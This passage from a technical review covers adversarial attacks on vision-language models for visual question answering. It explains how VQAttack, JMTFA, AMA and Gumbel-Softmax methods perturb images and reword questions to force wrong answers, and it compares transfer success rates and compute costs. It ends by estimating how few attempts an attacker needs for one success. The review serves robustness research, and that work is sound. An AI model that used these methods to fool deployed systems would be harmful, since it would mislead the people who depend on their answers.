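where M is the total number of iterations and w is the number of informative words. A question with three informative words gives ⌊20 / 4⌋ = 5, so the attacker changes the question at iterations 5, 10, 15 and 20. With two such words, the changes come at 6, 12 and 18. The added 1 matters most for a question with a single informative word. Without it, the only change would come at iteration 20, when the attacker could no longer adapt the image to the new wording.

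Yin and colleagues give two reasons for waiting. VQAv2 questions are short (6.21 words on average in the validation set, by their count), so searching for replacements twenty times would gain little. Frequent word changes also disturb the image search, since each new word makes the features, and therefore the gradient, jump.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the step size is 2, and the gradient step raises it under one wording and lowers it under another. If the wording alternated after every step, the value would move back and forth between 122 and 120. Five consecutive steps under the first wording would take it to 130.

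The argument is plausible, but the published ablations don't compare different intervals, and the VLAttack results are weak evidence against it. With more than ten candidate questions, VLAttack's combined stage changes the wording after every image step, and the attack did best when that stage received the most steps. However, VLAttack could query the victim model after each change, and the extra attempts may have outweighed any harm to the image search.

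### Transfer to other models

Yin and colleagues computed perturbations on each of five pre-trained models and used them against fine-tuned versions of the other four. The models were ViLT, ALBEF, TCL, VLMO-B and VLMO-L. The last two share a structure but have 175 million and 562 million parameters, respectively. VQAttack ran for twenty iterations, while the image attacks and Co-Attack ran for forty, because most VQAttack iterations include two gradient steps.

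On VQAv2, some of the success rates were:

| Source and victim | BERT-Attack | SSP (image only) | Co-Attack | VQAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL to ALBEF | 5.58% | 38.26% | 33.24% | 58.42% |
| ALBEF to TCL | 6.96% | 35.46% | 27.24% | 61.32% |
| TCL to VLMO-B | 7.52% | 23.88% | 18.32% | 47.48% |
| VLMO-B to TCL | 12.20% | 20.24% | 21.52% | 43.62% |
| TCL to ViLT | 6.68% | 11.04% | 11.22% | 21.80% |
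| VLMO-L to ViLT | 7.50% | 7.94% | 8.78% | 13.08% |

VQAttack did best in every pairing. Its success was highest between ALBEF and TCL, which have the same structure but different pre-training tasks, and never exceeded 21.80% against ViLT, which is built differently. The choice of source model matters as much as the choice of method, since SSP from TCL to ALBEF did better than VQAttack from any source to ViLT. Success on TextVQA was usually lower. From TCL to ALBEF, VQAttack reached 46.80%, SSP 31.80% and Co-Attack 26.10%.

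VQAttack was much stronger when the victim was a fine-tuned version of the source model. On VQAv2, its success then ranged from 61.60% on VLMO-L to 79.00% on ViLT. VLAttack had reached 78.05% on ViLT with the help of queries, but the two papers' results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that VQAttack made those queries unnecessary. The papers used different examples, and in the VQAttack paper every method also used random image transformations intended to improve transfer. On the same model and dataset, SSP rose from 50.36% in the VLAttack paper to 61.36% in the VQAttack paper, and Co-Attack rose from 35.13% to 50.12%.

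In the published VQAv2 results, the rows for ViLT to VLMO-L and ALBEF to VLMO-L match to two decimal places in six of the seven columns, differing only for SSP (13.08% and 21.56%). Two different source models are unlikely to produce such a match by chance, so one row is probably a copying error, and no claim should rest on either. These rows are two of the four tests of attacks transferred to VLMO-L from another model, so the problem affects any comparison between VLMO-B and VLMO-L. The TCL results don't have this problem, and they suggest that the larger VLMO-L is harder to attack, with VQAttack succeeding on 47.48% of examples for VLMO-B and 30.46% for VLMO-L.

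The reported sample sizes of 6,000 for VQAv2 and 1,000 for TextVQA also look uncertain. Every VQAv2 percentage in the comparison is a multiple of 0.02, which fits 5,000 examples much better than 6,000. A few TextVQA figures, such as 7.82% for a text attack, are impossible with exactly 1,000 examples. Most of the differences between VQAttack and the other methods are too large for this to matter, but small differences among the other methods are less reliable.

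### Whether changing both inputs is enough

Co-Attack changes both the image and the question, but when attacks computed on TCL were used against ALBEF, its success rate was five points lower than that of SSP, which changes only the image. Across VQAv2, SSP had the higher success rate in 13 of 18 pairings, excluding the two suspect rows. The two were closer on TextVQA, where Co-Attack was ahead in 11 of 20. In the VLAttack results, Co-Attack beat the best earlier image attack on BLIP and OFA but lost to it on ViLT and Unitab. Changing both inputs therefore isn't enough to make an attack better than a good image attack.

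The loss functions used to attack the image probably explain part of this. Co-Attack uses only the model's final embedding, while SSP disturbs features at an intermediate stage, and that disturbance may transfer better to another model. There is also little in a question to change. In the VQAv2 transfer tests, BERT-Attack alone succeeded on 5% to 13% of examples, so changing the question can't make up for a weaker image attack.

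Results differ for image-text retrieval. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well attacks computed on ALBEF transfer to TCL when the task is finding the right caption for a picture. Changing only the image with PGD succeeded in 3.06% of cases, while changing only the text with BERT-Attack succeeded in 12.64%. Changing both separately raised the rate to 17.60%, higher than the 15.21% for Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes.

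The image budget in that test was 2/255, an eighth of the one used in VLAttack and VQAttack, which partly explains the difference. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Lu and colleagues' method with both budgets, computing the attacks on ALBEF and applying them to CLIP. Its success rate against caption retrieval rose from 32.39% at 2/255 to 46.99% at 16/255. They also repeated the comparison between Co-Attack and separate changes to the image and text, this time from ALBEF to TCL, and the results were almost the same, at 18.65% for Co-Attack and 18.55% for separate changes.

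More rounds of updates can even reduce transfer. Lu and colleagues' method changes the text, then the image, then the text again. When Ren and colleagues removed the last stage, success from ALBEF to CLIP rose from 32.39% to 35.71%. That stage had pushed the image and text further apart on ALBEF, but the effect didn't carry over to CLIP, which they attribute to overfitting to the source model. They tested retrieval, so their result doesn't show that VQAttack's repeated word changes also reduce transfer.

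Ablations by Yin and colleagues give some idea of where VQAttack's improvement comes from. They compared four versions of the attack, transferred from TCL to VLMO-B. The simplest used only the image encoder's features. Adding the multimodal encoder improved success greatly, the masked-answer step raised it further, and the joint step raised it again. The first two additions improve the image loss and leave the question unchanged, so an important part of VQAttack's strength does not come from changing both inputs.

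The masked-answer step didn't always help. Adding it slightly lowered success on TextVQA when VLMO-B was the source and ViLT was the victim. Yin and colleagues suggest this happened because the two models were pre-trained differently. ViLT learned to fill in masked words from the start, whereas VLMO-B did so only after its image and text encoders had been trained separately. The full attack still did best in this test.

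The gain from the joint step is also hard to attribute to the new words alone, because the step changes the image once more and adds the text encoder's features to the loss. None of the four versions makes this extra image change without changing the question, so the comparison measures only the effect of the joint step as a whole.

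## 2024 to 2026: deciding how much to change the image and how much the question

VLAttack and VQAttack fix the strength of each change in advance, and their feature losses weight every image patch equally. Later attacks try to adapt the changes to each example by following the model's attention, reacting to its confidence, or computing gradients for the image and the question from one loss.

### Using attention to choose patches and words

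Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, assume full white-box access. Their Joint Multimodal Transformer Feature Attack (JMTFA) first estimates how much each image patch and each word contributed to the model's answer. In every transformer layer it takes each attention weight A and computes

max(0, A · ∂F/∂A)

where F is the model's output for its answer. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.2. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −0.3 gives −0.18, which the formula turns into zero. The model attended to that item, but more attention to it would have made the answer less likely. The attacker averages these scores over the layer's parallel sets of attention weights and multiplies the results across layers, to trace the influence back to the input.

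The scores guide both searches. On the image, the attacker runs forty PGD steps against the final layer's features, with each feature multiplied by its score, so the attack focuses mostly on the patches that produced the answer. In the question, the scores determine which words to replace first. The attacker can replace up to three words, choosing each replacement from 48 BERT-Attack candidates.

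Guan and colleagues tested four fine-tuned models on 5,000 questions from the VQAv2 validation set. ViLT and VisualBERT process the image and the question together from the start. LXMERT and VLE process them in separate streams that later exchange information. The image budget was 8/255, or 14/255 for VLE. These were the success rates:

| Victim | Image only | One word only | Three words only | Image and three words |
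|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 57.98% | 18.69% | 50.95% | 85.52% |
| VisualBERT | 53.42% | 28.41% | 37.68% | 76.49% |
| LXMERT | 55.50% | 33.93% | 59.45% | 84.14% |
| VLE | 68.06% | 26.54% | 66.49% | 88.27% |

Changing both inputs worked far better than changing either one, but much of the gain may come from having two chances to succeed. If the image attack and the three-word attack succeeded independently, at least one would work on 79.4% of the examples for ViLT, 71.0% for VisualBERT, 82.0% for LXMERT and 89.3% for VLE. The actual rates for changing both are within about six points of these. However, the two attacks probably succeed on many of the same easy questions. Two separate chances would then give lower rates than these, and more of the gain would come from combining the changes.

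A comparison with simpler attacks also gives coordination mixed support. On ViLT, plain PGD combined with a separate BERT-Attack reached 78.44%, against 85.52% for JMTFA and 51.05% for Co-Attack. On LXMERT, the same uncoordinated pair reached 94.34%, well above JMTFA, whose rate the paper gives as 84.14% in one table and 80.20% in another. Guan and colleagues nevertheless write that JMTFA surpasses the baselines.

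### Which input the models depend on

Guan and colleagues conclude that the text strongly influences how these models combine their inputs, and that the two-stream models rely on it more. Their VQA results support this only weakly. At the budgets in the table, the image attack did more damage than the three-word attack on every model except LXMERT. With a smaller image budget, 8/255 for VLE and 4/255 for the others, the results fit their conclusion: changing three words did more damage on both two-stream models, and changing the image did more on the other two. When only one word was changed, the image attack did more damage on every model, by more than 20 points. The ranking depends on the budgets, and there is no common scale for comparing a change of eight pixel levels with a change of three words.

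A second task, in which a model judges whether a statement about the position of objects is true, gives better evidence for their view. Changing three words succeeded in 59.73% of cases on LXMERT and 32.00% on VisualBERT, compared with 37.20% and 26.86% for the image attack. On ViLT, it did slightly worse than the image attack. But these statements are unusually sensitive to single words, since swapping "on" for "in" can make a true statement false. In the same experiment, the two changes worked against each other on LXMERT, where changing both inputs succeeded in 53.97% of cases, almost six points less than changing the words alone.

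Guan and colleagues also set a loose limit on changes to the text. They accept an altered question if its similarity to the original is at least 0.5, while VLAttack and VQAttack require 0.95. When they altered only one word, their success rate on ViLT was close to the 17.24% that BERT-Attack reached in the VLAttack tests, so the high rates come from altering a second and third word. Altering more words also damages the question. Five students, all native English speakers, scored 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from 0 to 1. The average scores for meaning ran from 0.42 to 0.60, depending on the victim model, and those for grammar from 0.40 to 0.56. Guan and colleagues call the altered questions largely indistinguishable from the originals, but scores near the middle of the scale hardly support that. Some of the successes are probably questions whose correct answer had changed.

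Yes/no questions were the hardest to attack. Under JMTFA, ViLT still answered 28.3% of them correctly, but only 1.3% of colour questions. Guan and colleagues noticed that the attacked models leaned towards "yes", which would leave them correct on many questions where "yes" was the right answer. The breakdown for LXMERT contains an error, since its overall accuracy of 12.60% is higher than its accuracy on any of the four question types.

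### Setting the strength from the model's confidence

JMTFA chooses where to make changes but keeps their size fixed. *AMA* (Adaptive Multimodal Attack; Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) varies the size as well. It attacks the image first, then the question, then both, in the same order as VLAttack.

In the first stage, the attacker measures each layer's importance by summing the absolute gradients of the loss over the layer's parameters, and perturbs the important layers more strongly. This requires a white-box model similar in structure to the victim, so the method needs more than the black-box access that Shi and colleagues claim for it. The attacker then adjusts the image to lower the cosine similarity between two vectors, one for the image and question together and one for the correct answer, and stops when the similarity levels off.

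The joint stage sets two strengths:

image strength = b · (1 + γd)

question strength = b · (1 − γd)

Here b is a base strength of 0.1, γ is 0.3, and d is the difficulty of the example, which rises as the model's confidence in its prediction falls. At a difficulty of 0, both strengths are 0.1. At 0.5, the image strength is 0.115 and the question strength is 0.085.

The reasoning is that a hard example needs a larger change to the image, while a smaller change to the question preserves its meaning. One could equally argue that the image needs a smaller change, because a model with little confidence in its answer should be the easiest to push to a different one. It is also unclear what a strength of 0.085 means for a question, since the attacker either replaces a word or leaves it alone.

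After each iteration, the attacker checks the model's new prediction and adjusts both changes. The image takes another gradient step. For the question, the attacker picks the candidate with the highest loss among those from BERT-Attack that pass a similarity test. In the published formulas, however, the image step uses the original question, and the choice of words uses the clean image. If the program follows these formulas, neither search uses the other's latest change, so the two are less closely coordinated than in Co-Attack or VQAttack.

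On VQAv2, AMA's single-input stage succeeded on 76.8% of examples for ViLT and 37.70% for BLIP. The full attack reached 89.56% and 61.82%, which is 11.5 and 13.0 points above VLAttack, but the improvement seems to come almost entirely from the first stage. VLAttack gained 12.9 points on ViLT and 23.7 on BLIP when it went beyond its image attack, and AMA gained 12.8 and 24.1 from its joint stage. The adaptive strengths and the feedback therefore added about as much as VLAttack's fixed schedule did. Shi and colleagues' ablations on 1,000 examples do show that both parts raised success. It is unclear whether their single-input figures cover the image alone or the image followed by the question. If they include successes from the question, the joint stage contributed somewhat more than this comparison suggests.

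The budgets make even the first-stage improvement hard to interpret. The image budget was 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, each pixel could shift by 51 levels out of 255, about three times the 16 allowed in the VLAttack paper. Shi and colleagues say that all methods had the same budget, but their figures for VLAttack and Co-Attack match those in the VLAttack paper. They probably copied the older results, in which case the larger budget could account for much of their lead.

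### Learning a distribution over questions

Both of these attacks still pick words from a list that BERT generates. In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) replace this list with a differentiable choice of words, so that one loss provides gradients for both the image and the question.

They start by training their own source model. A twelve-layer encoder with a structure based on ViLT turns an image and a question into a single vector. A language model expands the answer into a sentence, which a second encoder turns into another vector. Training pulls the two vectors together when the answer belongs to the image and question, and pushes them apart when the answer comes from a different example. The attack then changes the image and the question until their joint vector no longer points in the direction of the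 correct answer's vector.

For the image, the attacker uses PGD with a budget of 8/255. For the question, the attacker uses a table of scores with a row for each position in the question and a column for each word in the vocabulary. The higher a word's score, the more likely the attacker is to draw it for that position. Drawing words this way gives no usable gradient, because a slight rise in a score usually leaves the drawn word unchanged and occasionally replaces it with an entirely different one.

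Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in 2016, replaces the draw with a weighted blend of words. The weight of word i is

wᵢ = exp((θᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

where θ is the word's score, g is random noise from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and τ is a temperature. Take the last word of "What colour is the cat?" and a vocabulary of only three words:

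| | "cat" | "kitten" | "pet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score θ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Chance of being drawn | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Noise g in this round | 0.1 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| θ + g | 2.1 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Weight at τ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

In this round, "kitten" has the highest sum. With Gumbel noise, each word's chance of having the highest sum is exactly its chance in the second row, so picking the word with the highest sum is equivalent to drawing a word at random with those chances. At a temperature of 0.5, the source model receives a vector that is 27% "cat" and 73% "kitten". This blend matches no real word, but a small change in any score changes it slightly, so the gradient can pass through it.

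Suppose the similarity to the correct answer is 0.8 with "cat", 0.5 with "kitten" and 0.6 with "pet", and that a blend of the three words gives the weighted average, about 0.58. The gradient of this average is then 0.12 for the score of "cat", −0.12 for "kitten" and almost zero for "pet". A downhill step of size 1 lowers the score of "cat" from 2.0 to 1.88 and raises that of "kitten" from 1.0 to 1.12. After many such steps, the attacker draws real words from the final scores.

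At a temperature of 0.1, the blend is nearly a real word, but small changes in the scores have little effect unless two words are almost tied. Higher temperatures make the gradient smoother, but the search then optimizes mixtures that the victim will never receive, so the real words drawn at the end may do less harm.

Nothing in this device keeps the question's meaning, so Ramesh Babu and colleagues add two penalties to the loss:

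J = cos(r, a) + λ₁ · N + λ₂ · S

In this formula, r is the joint vector and a is the answer's vector. N is large when a language model assigns the new question a low probability, and S is large when the new question's meaning differs from the original's. These penalties discourage bad questions but don't rule them out. The attack will accept a change of meaning that lowers the first term enough, whereas a threshold of 0.95 would reject it.

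### High success rates without a breakdown

Ramesh Babu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 VQA examples that all their victim models had answered correctly. It succeeded on 94.3% of them against ViLT, 91.0% against BLIP and 80.43% against GIT, which generates its answers as text. The attacker neither queries these models nor uses their gradients. By comparison, VQAttack's success rate on VQAv2 never exceeded 61.32% when the victim wasn't a version of its source model.

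A transfer attack that succeeds nine times out of ten against BLIP would be a remarkable advance, but the paper does little to explain the result. It doesn't test the image change or the question change alone, so readers can't tell whether the success comes from the source model, the image search or the altered questions. The altered questions are an obvious possible explanation, because the attack sets no hard limit on how much their meaning can change.

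The comparisons with earlier attacks are also unreliable. The figures for ViLT and BLIP are the same as those in the VLAttack paper, which used a different image budget and different examples. For GIT, the paper gives 51.16% for Co-Attack and 78.82% for VLAttack, the same rates that the VLAttack paper reports for OFA. The claimed lead of less than two points on GIT therefore seems to compare attacks on two different models. The BLIP row may have a similar problem, because the paper describes InstructBLIP, a much larger model, as a victim but never describes BLIP.

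### Tests on commercial models

All the victim models so far are publicly downloadable, and most date from 2023 or earlier. *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the newer GPT-4o, but it studies a different attack, which changes only the image. The attack asks the victim to describe the image in one sentence and tries to make the description match a caption chosen in advance. It uses two gradients for the image, one from the caption and one from a picture generated from the caption. These gradients conflicted in 15.5% of samples at the first step and 83.5% at the last. The method removes the part of the picture's gradient that opposes the caption's.

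On GPT-4o this raised the success rate to 96%, from 92% with a simple weighted sum of the two gradients. An attack counted as a success if the similarity between the description and the chosen caption was above 0.3. This doesn't measure whether an attack causes wrong answers to questions or bypasses safety rules. The question was also left unaltered, so the result can't show what changing a second input adds.

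A brief search turned up no dual attack on VQA tested on a model first released in 2025 or 2026. The newest targets were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, all first released in 2024. In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, Fang, Fang and Wang (2026) attacked these three with a universal perturbation of the image and the prompt. They measured how closely the output matched a chosen phrase, so their figures can't be compared with rates of wrong answers. It is an open question whether the newest models are more resistant to coordinated changes.

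### How much the second input adds

Raw gains are misleading when the image attack is already strong. An attack that succeeds on 90% of examples with the image alone can gain at most ten points. The last column of the table below therefore shows the gain divided by the share of answers that survived the image attack. For VLAttack on ViLT, 34.8% survived and the full attack gained 12.9 points, or 37% of that share.

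| Attack and victim | Gain over the image alone, in points | Image limit | Limit on the question | Gain as a share of surviving answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAttack on ViLT | 12.9 | 16/255 | one word, similarity above 0.95 | 37% |
| VLAttack on BLIP | 23.7 | 16/255 | one word, similarity above 0.95 | 32% |
| Guan and colleagues, four models | 20.2 to 28.6 | 8/255 (VLE: 14/255) | three words, similarity of at least 0.5 | 50% to 66% |
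| Shi and colleagues on ViLT | 12.8 (baseline may include the question) | 0.2 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Shi and colleagues on BLIP | 24.1 (baseline may include the question) | 0.2 | 0.15 | 39% |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues, three models | not measured | 8/255 | penalties only | not measured |

Changing the question broke about a third of the surviving answers under VLAttack's strict limit, and half to two thirds under Guan and colleagues' loose one. This is what we would expect if the freedom to alter the question mattered more than how the changes to image and question were coordinated, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Shi and colleagues' limit of 0.15 doesn't help settle this, because they describe it as a minimum similarity, which would allow almost any question, but may have meant a maximum distance.

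*JECA^2* (2026), a paper from outside VQA, describes a white-box attack on a model for forensic image analysis. The attack succeeded on 80.3% of examples with the image alone, 73.5% with the text alone and 87.2% with both. The gain of 6.9 points over the image alone is equal to 35% of the answers that survived the image-only attack, which is at the lower end of the range. However, the text part of the attack modifies the model's word vectors directly, which someone typing a question can't do.

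The attacks also differ in how they use access to the victim model. Guan and colleagues use its gradients, part of VLAttack's gain comes from repeated queries, and Ramesh Babu and colleagues use neither. The choice of victim also affects the results, since the same attack gained almost twice as many points on BLIP as on ViLT.

The choice of examples has a less visible effect. The VLAttack tests used examples that the victim model under attack answered correctly, while Ramesh Babu and colleagues used only those that all their victim models answered correctly, which favours easier questions. Shi and colleagues divide successes by all the examples they attempted. If some of those answers were already wrong before the attack, the success rate depends on how Shi and colleagues counted them. A survey of the wider field, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), also reports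 that evaluation protocols are fragmented, though mainly outside vision and language.

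## What the iterative loop costs

Most of the attacks described so far need dozens of gradient passes for each image-question pair, and a published comparison covers thousands of pairs, several models and several rival attacks. Researchers without enough compute for all of this have to use fewer examples or fewer steps, and an attack with too few steps makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Why the steps have to run in order

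PGD computes each gradient at the image that the previous step produced. If S stands for one complete step, three steps give

x₃ = S(S(S(x₀)))

The attacker needs x₂ before computing x₃, so a second processor can't shorten the search for a single image. If a gradient pass takes 20 milliseconds, a hundred steps on one image take two seconds. A thousand processors could attack a thousand images in that time, but they wouldn't finish any one image sooner.

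Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, write the cost of an attack as the sum of the costs of its steps. For a dual attack on a whole test set, the sum has two more levels:

C = Σᵢ Σₜ Σₖ cᵢₜₖ

Here i indexes the examples, t the steps for each example, and k the losses whose gradients the attacker computes in that step. If the attacker repeats the search from several starting points, the total grows in proportion to the number of starting points.

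Hou and colleagues estimate that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes 40 to 200 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction. They count each gradient pass as two forward runs, which is about right for an attack. In training, the backward run computes gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate results, and it takes about twice as much work as the forward run. An attacker doesn't need the parameter gradients, and skipping them saves about half of the backward run's work. If the program computes them anyway, each gradient pass takes closer to the work of three forward runs.

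A gradient pass also needs more memory than a prediction. The backward run uses the intermediate results of the forward run, so the program has to keep them for every layer, whereas during a prediction it can discard them along the way. The program can free this memory after each step, so peak memory depends on the size of the model and the image, and hardly at all on the number of steps.

### Counting one run of VQAttack

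The schedule that Yin and colleagues published is detailed enough to count the passes. The numbers that follow are arithmetic, not measurements. Take a question with three informative words and three accepted answers. In each of the twenty iterations, the feature step takes one gradient pass. The masked-answer step takes one pass per accepted answer, because each answer has its own sentence. A question of this length has four joint steps, which add one pass each:

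20 × (1 + 3) + 4 = 84 gradient passes

For 6,000 such examples the total is 504,000. At two forward runs per pass, attacking one example costs as much as 168 predictions.

The number of accepted answers affects the total most. The attack takes 44 passes with one accepted answer and 124 with five. The number of informative words has little effect, since going from one to five adds only four joint steps.

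The count of 84 assumes that one backward run supplies the gradients for both the image and the words in a joint step. If the program computes the word gradients again after changing the image, the total is 88. With some models, the program can also reuse work across the three masked sentences. ALBEF encodes the image separately, so a program could run its twelve-layer image encoder once and repeat only the layers that process the sentence. ViLT processes the image and the sentence together, so almost nothing can be reused.

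VQAttack makes 44 image updates, close to the 40 iterations of the rival attacks, but it uses about twice as many gradient passes as they do in this example. Some of its lead could therefore come from extra computation, though probably only a small part, since VLAttack's success on ViLT didn't improve when its total went from 40 steps to 80.

VQAttack also calls ChatGPT to generate the masked sentences. The published pseudo-code puts these calls inside the loop, so it requests three sentences at each of 20 steps, or 60 per example and 360,000 for 6,000 examples. Most of them would be repeats. The question changes only four times, and the last change comes after the final image step, so the loop uses four wordings. With three answers for each wording, twelve sentences per example are enough, or 72,000 in total. Reusing them would also save time, because the image search can't continue until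 the sentences for the current question arrive.

### The number of possible questions

Suppose a question has W informative words, and the attacker can keep each one or replace it with any of K substitutes. The number of possible questions is

(K + 1)^W

If each of three words can be kept or replaced with one of ten substitutes, there are 11³ = 1,331 combinations. With the 48 candidates per word that Guan and colleagues used, there are 117,649, and a question with five informative words has about 282 million.

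Trying all 1,331 versions of a single short question with one image takes 1,331 forward runs, which is slow but possible. For 6,000 examples, it takes almost eight million runs, and the results no longer apply once the image changes. To find the best combination of image and question, an attacker would have to run the image search separately for each version. At twenty steps each, this takes 26,620 gradient passes per example, over 300 times as many as VQAttack uses.

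The simplest way to shrink the search is to change only one word, as Co-Attack and VLAttack do. Three words with ten substitutes each then give 31 possible questions, including the original. VQAttack can change several words but never compares the combinations. One backward run is enough to rank all thirty substitutes in a single list, and once one of them passes the similarity test, the others for that word drop off. A joint step therefore needs at most thirty similarity checks, so the four joint steps need at most 120. (Yin and colleagues don't give their value of K, so ten is only an illustration.)

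These checks take little computation because they don't involve the image. ALBEF's text encoder has six layers, so a run on a question of, say, ten word pieces processes 6 × 10 = 60 vectors. Its image encoder, with twelve layers and 576 patches, processes 6,912. By this rough measure, a run on the question takes less than 1% of the computation of a run on the image. VQAttack also has to compute a vector for each substitute in the context of the question. If the sentence encoder is similar in size to the text encoder, 120 such runs and 120 similarity checks would take about as much computation as two forward runs of the image encoder. BERT's candidates add little, because the attacker can generate the whole list once at the start.

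Testing a question together with the image is far more expensive, so VLAttack saves work by checking similarity before it queries the victim.

Ranking substitutes individually saves computation but leaves out how they interact. Suppose replacing "small" with "little" and "cat" with "kitten" would raise the loss by 0.10 each and by 0.20 together, while replacing them with "tiny" and "pet" would raise it by only 0.05 each but by 0.90 together. Ranking by individual scores would select the first pair, even though the second raises the loss far more. The fixed candidate list has a similar weakness. BERT selects substitutes for "small" that fit the original sentence, and the list isn't updated after "cat" is replaced.

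### What a query saves

The attacker can check whether to continue by querying the victim model, which takes one forward pass. VLAttack can therefore stop after twenty gradient passes instead of forty if its first stage succeeds.

*VLATTACK* reports success rates of 65.20% on ViLT and 25.04% on BLIP for the image attack alone. If the first stage did equally well, the average number of passes would be roughly 27 at most on ViLT and 35 on BLIP. The published rates probably come from forty image steps, so the real averages could be somewhat higher. Either way, a model that resists the attack takes more passes to test than one that fails immediately.

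VQAttack makes no queries, so it runs the full 84 passes even on easy examples. But querying has drawbacks too. VLAttack makes up to 61 queries per example, so 5,000 examples that all reached that maximum would take 305,000. On a researcher's own machine, each query is just another forward run, but the operator of a commercial service could charge for the queries, limit them or notice the pattern.

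### How much more steps help

*JECA²* (Qian, 2026) measured how the success of its attack on an image-forensics model depends on the number of iterations. At 100 iterations, the attack takes 8.2 seconds per image. The other times in the table assume that time is proportional to the number of iterations.

| Iterations | Success rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.4% | about 4.1 s |
| 100 | 87.2% | 8.2 s |
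| 200 | 88.5% | about 16.4 s |

Raising the number of iterations from 50 to 100 increases success by 4.8 points and takes about four seconds longer. Doubling again to 200 adds 1.3 points and about eight seconds, and that gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points across five random seeds. Qian writes that success levels off at around 60 iterations, which fits the table only if most of the 4.8 points came between iterations 50 and 60.

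The search can also waste steps. Qian's attack computes gradients through a map of the model's attention that itself depends on gradients, which makes the search unstable. Without three stabilizing measures, the loss diverged in 23.4% of cases, and the attack succeeded on only 71.2% of examples after the same 100 iterations.

VLAttack's success levelled off too, but in *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) found that more iterations and a smaller minimum step size still lowered the victim model's scores on captioning and on TextVQA. They attacked the image with APGD, a version of PGD that shrinks its step size when progress stalls.

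Finer steps can bring a pixel closer to the value that gives the highest loss. Suppose that value is 123, and the search starts at 120 with steps of 2. It goes to 122, then 124, then alternates between the two. A step of 1 would let it reach 123. Steps smaller than one level can improve the image further, but part of that benefit may disappear if the attacker has to save the image in an ordinary file, which stores only whole levels.

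The results don't give one number of steps that is always enough. Ren and colleagues' retrieval tests also suggest that a step that improves the attack on the source model may not help a transfer attack. Long searches are therefore easiest to justify when the attacker has the victim model's gradients, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Measured time and memory

Attacks with similar iteration counts can have very different running times. Qian timed several attacks on the same victim model, using one RTX 4090 graphics card and one image at a time. Two of them, CroPA and CMI, are earlier attacks on vision-language models that Qian adapted to this task. The time for the image-only version is the full attack's time minus the 2.4 seconds that the text part adds.

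| Attack | Iterations | Time per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 0.1 s | 66.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 2.1 s | 72.8% |
| CroPA | 100 | 4.2 s | 78.6% |
| CMI | 100 | 5.5 s | 79.5% |
| Qian, image only | 100 | about 5.8 s | 80.3% |
| Qian, image and text | 100 | 8.2 s | 87.2% |

All but the first of these attacks run for 100 iterations, and the slowest of those takes almost four times as long as the fastest. In the full attack, computing the attention maps takes 3.5 seconds, which is longer than an entire PGD run. Iterating also added little to the success rate by itself on this victim model. One gradient step reached nine tenths of PGD's success rate in about a twentieth of the time, and the better loss functions raised the rate more than the other 99 steps did.

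The memory figures in the same comparison, from 6 to 14 gigabytes, look too low. The victim contains a language model with seven billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, before counting intermediate results. Qian may have compressed the model, but the figures are a safer guide to relative memory use than to the hardware an attacker would need.

Attacking a newer large vision-language model can take much longer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked the image input of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on an H100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The attack ran for more than twenty minutes on an example without succeeding when they computed gradients through the whole model, but took about 100 seconds when they computed them through the image encoder alone.

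The encoder has 670 million of the model's 3.7 billion parameters, so its size would explain a speed-up of about five and a half times, but the actual difference was at least twelve times. The full-model attack probably had a harder search as well as slower steps. It never succeeded, so twenty minutes is only the length of the attempt. This is also a single timing, for an attack on image descriptions with an unchanged prompt, so it is weak evidence of how long a dual attack on VQA would take.

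On Qwen2.5-VL and a second model, Granite-Vision, the full attack used 44% to 47% of the card's memory (35 to 38 gigabytes), while the encoder-only attack used 13% to 16% (10 to 13 gigabytes). Qwen's parameters take up 7.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, so most of the memory in the full attack probably held intermediate results for the backward pass. Zini and colleagues note that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen has the same encoder, which makes up just 0.9% of that model. A gradient pass through the whole larger model would take roughly twenty times as much computation as one through the small version.

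Yin and colleagues ran VQAttack on one A100 graphics card but don't report running time or memory use. Timings from other papers suggest a range for its half-million gradient passes. PGD in Qian's comparison took 21 milliseconds per step, and at that rate 504,000 passes would take about three hours. Zini and colleagues used fifty steps in their experiments. If their 100 seconds covered all fifty, each step took two seconds, and 504,000 passes would take nearly twelve days on one card. The five models that Yin and colleagues attacked have at most 562 million parameters, so their run probably took much closer to three hours than to twelve days.

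### One success or a whole test set

An attacker needs only one wrong answer that serves their purpose. Even at VQAttack's 21.80% success rate when transferring from TCL to ViLT, an attacker who could choose freely among pictures and questions would need fewer than five attempts on average. At 84 gradient passes each, that is about 385 passes, which would take seconds or minutes on a small source model. Fooling the victim model on one particular picture may take longer, but the attacker can add steps, try new starting points or switch to another source model. The computing time protects a system mainly when the attacker has to alter many inputs or alter them quickly. At eight seconds per image, for example, an attacker could not perturb a live video feed frame by frame.

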